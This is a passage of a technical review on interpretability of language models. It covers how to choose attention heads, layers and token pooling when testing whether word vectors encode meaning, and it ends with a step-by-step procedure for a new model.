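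Interference would produce the same result. The comparison used raw vectors, and its figures combine all the sampled layers, which could hide a layer where the parallelograms hold. Finding the concept heads in Gemma-3-27B and repeating the comparison with a lens would show whether the parallelograms are missing or only obscured.

### Choosing heads by similarity instead of copying

The concept lens depends on how its heads were selected. Patching finds heads that change the model's output, but those heads may not represent a meaning consistently. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to compare heads selected by patching with heads selected for consistency. They presented each relation between words, such as "is the opposite of", in three formats: English examples, examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

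For each head, they calculated the similarity between its outputs on each pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with a table that contains 1 where two prompts share a relation and 0 where they don't. A head scores well if its outputs for a relation such as "opposite" are similar across prompt formats. They also ranked the heads by patching. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-20 lists shared only one head, although both sets of heads lay at similar depths.

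The difference showed when they added the summed outputs of the top heads to the model's vector in a new English prompt, to make the model give the opposite of "salty". The table gives the token whose probability rose most in Llama 3.1 70B.

| Format the vector came from | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | *sweet* (+56 points) | *sweet* (+49 points) |
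| French examples | *su*, the start of a French word (+31 points) | *sweet* (+54 points) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53 points) | *sweet* (+35 points) |

The heads chosen by patching had the larger effect when the formats matched, but they carried the format along with the relation. The concept lens may have the same problem, because its heads were also chosen by patching. In both Llama models that Feucht, Todd and colleagues tested, the top concept head is also the top "function vector" head, the kind that Opiełka and colleagues found to mix relation and format. But the concept heads as a group carried "child" from a Spanish–Italian prompt into Chinese, which is some evidence that they can separate a concept from its original context.

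Opiełka and colleagues' method could be adapted to single words by putting 1 in the table for pairs of words that are synonyms or translations, and 0 for pairs that only look alike or are unrelated. This would select heads by the criterion that defines a word concept rather than by their ability to copy names.

The tests of the lens also lack this comparison. Analogies test the relation between two words and can't test whether synonyms share a vector. In a space that represented only meaning, *boat* − *ship* would be close to zero, so adding that difference to another word's vector would return the same word. A more direct test would apply both lenses to *boat*, *ship* and *coat* at the same layer. If the lenses do what their names suggest, *boat* should be closer to *ship* with the concept lens and closer to *coat* with the token lens.

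## How should a layer be chosen, checked and reported?

A researcher who uses a lens to separate meaning from spelling must still choose which layer to apply it to. Researchers use four rules: read every model at the same relative depth, sweep the layers and take the best one, combine a band of layers, or pick a separate layer for each word. The sweep is the safest for testing word concepts in a new model, provided the researcher chooses the layer on one set of words and measures the score on another.

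### A fixed relative depth

Reading every model at the same fraction of its depth lowers the score little when the score hardly depends on the layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares probes at ten depths in a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model, using truthfulness, sentiment and a set of factual questions. The AUROC for each model and target varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the depth upward.

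But a depth that suits one target can miss another. *Context Is King*, a 2026 paper, used a prompt that gave the days of the week a new order and scored how well the arrangement of their vectors matched it. It read the vectors at a fixed depth of 75%. A full sweep showed that this depth scored close to the best layer in a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters (0.86 against 0.88) but further below it in a Qwen model with 27 billion (0.80 against 0.91). The match with the new order appeared only in the upper layers, where the match with the usual order fell to zero, so someone looking for the usual order at 75% depth would have found little trace of it.

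A fixed depth also ignores how many layers a model takes to assemble words, which varies with its position encoding, so it is a reasonable default only after a sweep has shown that scores change little at nearby layers. Busigin and Pinter made this check for canonicity and found that, in every model they tested, how well it indicated the model's predictions had levelled off across the late layers.

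### The best layer of a sweep

A sweep adapts the layer to the model and the task, but its highest score is usually too high. Suppose all 32 layers of a model are equally good, and a probe is right about 70% of words at each. With 200 test words, the standard error of one layer's score is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.0324, or about 3.2 percentage points

The highest of 32 independent scores lies, on average, about 2.07 standard errors above the true value:

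2.07 × 3.24 = 6.7 percentage points

The researcher would report about 77% accuracy for the best layer, although every layer's true accuracy is 70%. If the embedding scored 70%, the layers would appear to add almost seven points even though they added none.

Real layers aren't independent. Neighbouring vectors differ only by what one block adds, so their probes tend to fail on the same words. As a simple approximation, let r be the correlation between the errors in any two layers' scores. The luck that all layers share raises or lowers them together and can't make one of them win, which leaves:

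bias ≈ 6.7 × √(1 − r)

At r = 0.9, the bias is about 2.1 points.

Choosing the layer on separate data removes this inflation. The researcher picks the best layer on 200 words and then scores only that layer on 200 others. The luck that made the layer win doesn't carry over to the new words, so its expected score is 70% again, with the usual standard error. If some layers really are better than others, a small selection set may lead the researcher to pick a slightly worse one. The reported score can then be lower than the best layer's, but the selection still doesn't inflate it.

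Cross-validation serves the same purpose when words are scarce. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested how well vectors from 16 models reveal facts about a word's letters, such as which one comes last. They divided the data into three parts, keeping all examples of a word in the same part. For each part, they chose the layer using the other two, then scored that layer on the remaining part. The highest score in the sweep exceeded this fairer estimate by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. For their 800 examples and 12 layers, the calculation above would give a gap of 2.6 points if the layers were independent and accuracy were 70%. A smaller gap would be expected from correlated layers.

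The effect can be larger on other data. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured it in networks that process electrical recordings of the brain:

selection penalty = highest test score of any layer − test score of the layer chosen on validation data

The penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, choosing the layer on the test data changed whether an internal layer seemed better than the output. Some of this may come from poor layer choices rather than lucky test scores, because on several benchmarks the validation and test recordings came from different people. For words, the selection set should resemble the test set in word frequency and number of tokens per word.

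A sweep also needs a task that is neither too easy nor solvable from surface features alone. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) shows both problems in tests of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On an easy set of sentences, probes for social bias were almost perfect at every depth, so the sweep gave no reason to prefer any layer. On a harder set, the last layer was never the best, but layer 1 or 2 was the best in five of eight cases. The paper attributes these early peaks to particular words that revealed the bias, which early layers encode most strongly. A concept sweep that peaks this early may likewise be detecting particular words rather than the concept.

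If several layers tie, a rule fixed in advance prevents researchers from picking the one that suits their result. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated score, using only training data. For multi-token words, this tie-break should apply only to layers after the model has assembled the word from its tokens.

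### A band of layers

Combining several layers makes the result depend less on the choice of any one layer, and it suits concepts that are best read at different depths. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) finds the best layer separately for each concept in a Llama model that handles images and text. The best layers for image concepts were mostly at 78% to 90% of the model's depth, while those for text concepts were more scattered, and some were much earlier. Using a single layer would therefore work better for some text concepts than for others.

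Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, combined layers instead of choosing one. To detect environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from company reports and news, they trained a separate probe on almost every layer, then trained a second classifier to combine the probes' scores. To prevent leakage, they trained the second classifier on scores from probes that had not been trained on the sentence being scored.

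This works well for classifying texts, but it doesn't produce one vector per word that a researcher could compare with another word's. For *boat* and *ship*, a simpler option is to compute their cosine similarity at each layer of the band and average the results. Averaging the vectors themselves would give later layers more weight, because vectors tend to get longer with depth.

The idea that a band contains one special layer where the concept has settled has less support. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes a "handoff" layer, just after the layers that build a concept. Probes there were more precise than at the concept's peak layer in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%). But the handoff layer is also deeper, and once the comparison allowed for depth, probes there were more precise in only 263 cases (53.3%), which was not a statistically significant advantage. Most of the gain seems to come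 from reading at a deeper layer, regardless of where the concept settles.

### A separate layer for each word

Words need different numbers of layers to assemble, so one could read each word as soon as it is ready. Kaplan and colleagues did this to add words to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary:

1. Run Patchscopes on the vector at the word's last token after every layer, and keep the vector from the earliest layer at which the model writes the whole word.
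2. Apply that layer's rotation, fitted on single tokens, to turn the vector into an input embedding. A second rotation gives the vector that the model needs to predict the word.
3. Adjust the new entries with two small trained corrections, using 20 million tokens of text, while the original model stays unchanged.

In the baseline, each new word started with the average of its tokens' vectors and then went through the same training. New-token accuracy is how often the model predicted the new entry when that word came next. Overall accuracy covers all words.

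| | WikiText (English) | PubMed (biomedical) | Arabic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempted words recovered | 72.9% | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| New-token accuracy, averaged embeddings | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| New-token accuracy, recovered vectors | 0.171 | 0.180 | 0.402 |
| Overall accuracy, original model | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.535 |
| Overall accuracy, averaged embeddings | 0.473 | 0.479 | 0.211 |
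| Overall accuracy, recovered vectors | 0.519 | 0.511 | 0.532 |

The recovered vectors more than doubled new-token accuracy over averaged embeddings on WikiText and more than tripled it in Arabic, with almost no loss in overall accuracy. This is good evidence that the model can use the vectors as words, but it doesn't show that the earliest successful layer is better than the next one, because the experiment didn't compare layers.

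The rule also fits vocabulary expansion better than a concept test, because a model may be able to spell a word before it represents its meaning. If *boat* is read from layer 3 and *corkscrew* from layer 7, part of the distance between their vectors reflects the difference between the layers. Kaplan and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating every vector into the embedding space. Researchers comparing words from different layers would also need this step.

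### What changes when fragments count as words

Mehta and colleagues extended the method to languages whose words tokenizers split into many pieces. Odia, for example, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content in Qwen3-30B-A3B, their main model. Their version, FragMend, adds fragments as well as whole words, if the model can generate the fragment from the vector at the fragment's last token. With only 1,000 training texts, it added two to three times as many entries as adding whole words alone.

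A fragment such as *the* can occur in both "they" and "either", so it can have several candidate vectors. Mehta and colleagues either averaged the candidates or kept the one the model could spell from the earliest layer. The table shows accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test. The refined version leaves out fragments shorter than three characters and prefers vectors from whole words.

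| Language | Average, basic | Earliest layer, basic | Average, refined | Earliest layer, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 44.8% | 44.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| Gujarati | 50.1% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Odia | 44.7% | 49.0% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Burmese | 50.2% | 54.4% | 62.2% | 61.6% |

Using the earliest layer raised scores by four to five points in three languages in the basic version, but by at most two points after the refinements, and results were slightly worse in Amharic and Burmese. Leaving out very short fragments helped more, by up to 15 points. The evidence for choosing the earliest layer is therefore modest, even in the application this choice was designed for.

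For whole words, the recovered vectors worked better than simpler starting points in most languages with non-Latin scripts, but averaged embeddings did best in languages with Latin scripts. The recovered vectors also did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, perhaps because the model has learned too little about their words to assemble them well.

### Words that no layer recovers

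A rule that needs a successful readout gives no layer for words whose readout fails. Vocabulary expansion can reasonably leave these words out, because the tokenizer can keep splitting them. But leaving them out of a concept test biases the sample. For instance, the Arabic result of 0.402 covers only the 16% of words that Patchscopes could recover.

The missing words are probably rarer than the rest. Mehta and colleagues generally found lower recovery rates with larger collections of text, which they attribute to the greater number of rare words. Kaplan and colleagues' classifier for words and nonwords also tended to label rare and complex words as nonwords.

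In an invented example, a list contains 500 common and 500 rare words, and Patchscopes recovers 90% of the common words and 30% of the rare ones. On a test of whether a word is closer to its synonyms than to its look-alikes, common words pass 80% of the time and rare words 50%.

| | Common words | Rare words | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 500 | 500 | 65.0% |
| Recovered words only | 450 | 150 | 72.5% |

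Dropping the unrecovered words raises the pass rate by 7.5 points, even though the model and the layer are the same. Giving each recovered rare word more weight would restore the 65% only if unrecovered rare words pass as often as recovered ones, and they may well pass less often.

It is better to keep every word and read each one at a layer that doesn't depend on that word's recovery, such as the layer chosen for words with the same number of tokens. The researcher can then report recovered and unrecovered words separately. If the unrecovered words pass the concept test about as often as the recovered ones, the problem was in the readout. If they fail, the model may not represent them well, though another layer or position might still give better results.

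Changing the readout prompt is also worthwhile. Mehta and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B recovered fewer words than the 2B model. They examined 40 words per language that only one of the two models recovered. For nearly half of the Gujarati words and 30% of the Odia words, the 4B model produced reasoning or invented instructions at some layer instead of repeating the word. The 2B model never did this. Some of the 4B model's failures may therefore reflect how it responds to the prompt rather than what the vector contains.

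### Why pooling and layer belong in one test

The best way to pool a word's token vectors, such as averaging them or keeping only the last, depends on the layer, because the last token can represent the whole word only after the model has assembled the word from its tokens.

Testing the two choices one after the other can miss the best pair. These accuracies are invented:

| | Average of tokens | Last token |
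|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 70% | 60% |
| Layer 12 | 72% | 76% |

A researcher who compared pooling methods at layer 3 would choose the average, then find that layer 12 works best with it and end up with 72%. Testing all four combinations would reveal the one that scores 76%. But a larger search also lets luck inflate the best score more. Three pooling methods at 32 layers give 96 candidates, and if these were independent, the bias in the earlier example would grow from 6.7 to about 8 points. The researcher should therefore use the selection data to choose the pooling method and layer together.

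Experiments on longer texts support testing the layer and the choice of tokens together. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) separated rhetorical from genuine questions in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. With a direction computed as the difference between the two classes' averages, the last token and the mean of all tokens did about equally well in early layers, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, the last token was generally better and reached about 0.8. With trained classifiers, the mean did no better than the last token.

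The broadest comparison is Agarwal's *POOLBENCH* (2026), which covers 19 pooling methods and 17 properties of passages, such as academic tone and toxicity. For each model, Agarwal chose from three candidate layers the one where the plain mean did best, then compared all the methods at that layer. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the methods.

| Model and layer | Last token | Mean | Hierarchical window |
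|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 31 | 0.777 | 0.767 | 0.780 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 28 | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.784 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 16 | 0.751 | 0.768 | 0.776 |

The last token beat the mean only in Llama, the one model read at its final block. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the last token improves with depth, but each row uses a different model, so the model could also be the cause. Using the mean to choose the layer avoids favouring the eventual winner, as Agarwal intended, but it may still favour the mean over methods that work best at other layers.

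Agarwal found that scores at different candidate layers correlated at 0.96 to 0.99, and concludes that the layer hardly affects the ranking. But this doesn't show that one can choose pooling and layer separately, because the correlations cover every combination of property and pooling method. Some properties scored about 0.95 and others about 0.4 whatever the method, while most of the competitive methods differed by only 0.01 or 0.02. The large differences between properties would keep the correlation high even if the ranking of the methods changed from layer to layer.

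Other choices can matter more than pooling. In the same benchmark, the choice of method for computing a property's direction changed the average AUROC by 0.15, about nine times the gap between the best pooling method and the last token.

The best pooling method for a word depends on what the researcher wants to read, and can't be inferred from results for whole passages. Acharya and colleagues could read a word's final letter better from its last token (31 points above a baseline that used only surface features) than from the mean across its tokens (18 points above), but the mean was better for the first letter and the most frequent letter. For sentences, Hazenoot and colleagues found that the last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum across tokens worked best for the other two. Researchers testing for concepts should therefore use concept data to choose the pooling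 method.

### A procedure for a new model

The following steps test whether a model's vectors place words by meaning:

1. **Fix the layer numbering.** Record the embedding and the residual stream after every block, state which number refers to which vector, and check the first few entries by hand.

2. **Sort the words by token count.** Keep words of one, two, three and more tokens in separate groups. Balance frequency between the groups where possible, or the comparison will confuse rare words with long ones.

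3. **Find the assembly depth for each group.** Use activation patching on artificially split words, and flag badly assembled ones with a simple probe. For words that the tokenizer naturally splits, also check when the vectors of real words separate from those of shuffled nonwords. Use the later of the two estimates as the lower limit.

4. **Run the sweep with surface controls.** At every layer and for each pooling method, count how often a synonym or translation is closer than a look-alike. Add the embedding baseline and a baseline that uses only spelling, length and frequency. It also helps to run a probe for letters alongside, because Acharya and colleagues could still read the first and last letters at the word's own tokens in all 16 models.

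5. **Choose on separate data.** Pick the layer and the pooling method on one set of word families and score them on another. Choose the prompt this way too. Hazenoot and colleagues acknowledge that they picked prompts partly on the sentences they later used for scoring, and with last-token pooling, accuracy differed by three to five points between the seven prompts they compared.

6. **Confirm by intervention.** In "A boat is a kind of", replace the vector at *boat* with the one for *coat* from the same layer, and check whether the continuation changes from vehicles to clothing. Replacing it with *ship* should change much less. The swap will lose its effect at late layers, because later positions have already drawn on the original *boat*. If it has no effect at the chosen layer, the model no longer relies on that vector for this question, even if a probe can read it. A whole vector also carries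 spelling, so a stricter version changes only the direction that the probe uses. A failure of this stricter version is weak evidence against the probe, since Agarwal found that directions which detect a property well often have little effect on what the model writes.

7. **Report the whole curve.** Show the score at every layer for each token count, with error bars and both baselines, and mark the chosen layer. State how many layers, pooling methods and prompts were in the search, and how many words the readout never recovered. Give the exact text before the word as well. In Acharya and colleagues' experiments, changing it from "The word" to "In the word" raised probe accuracy by two to five points, so smaller differences between layers measured with different prompts may mean nothing.
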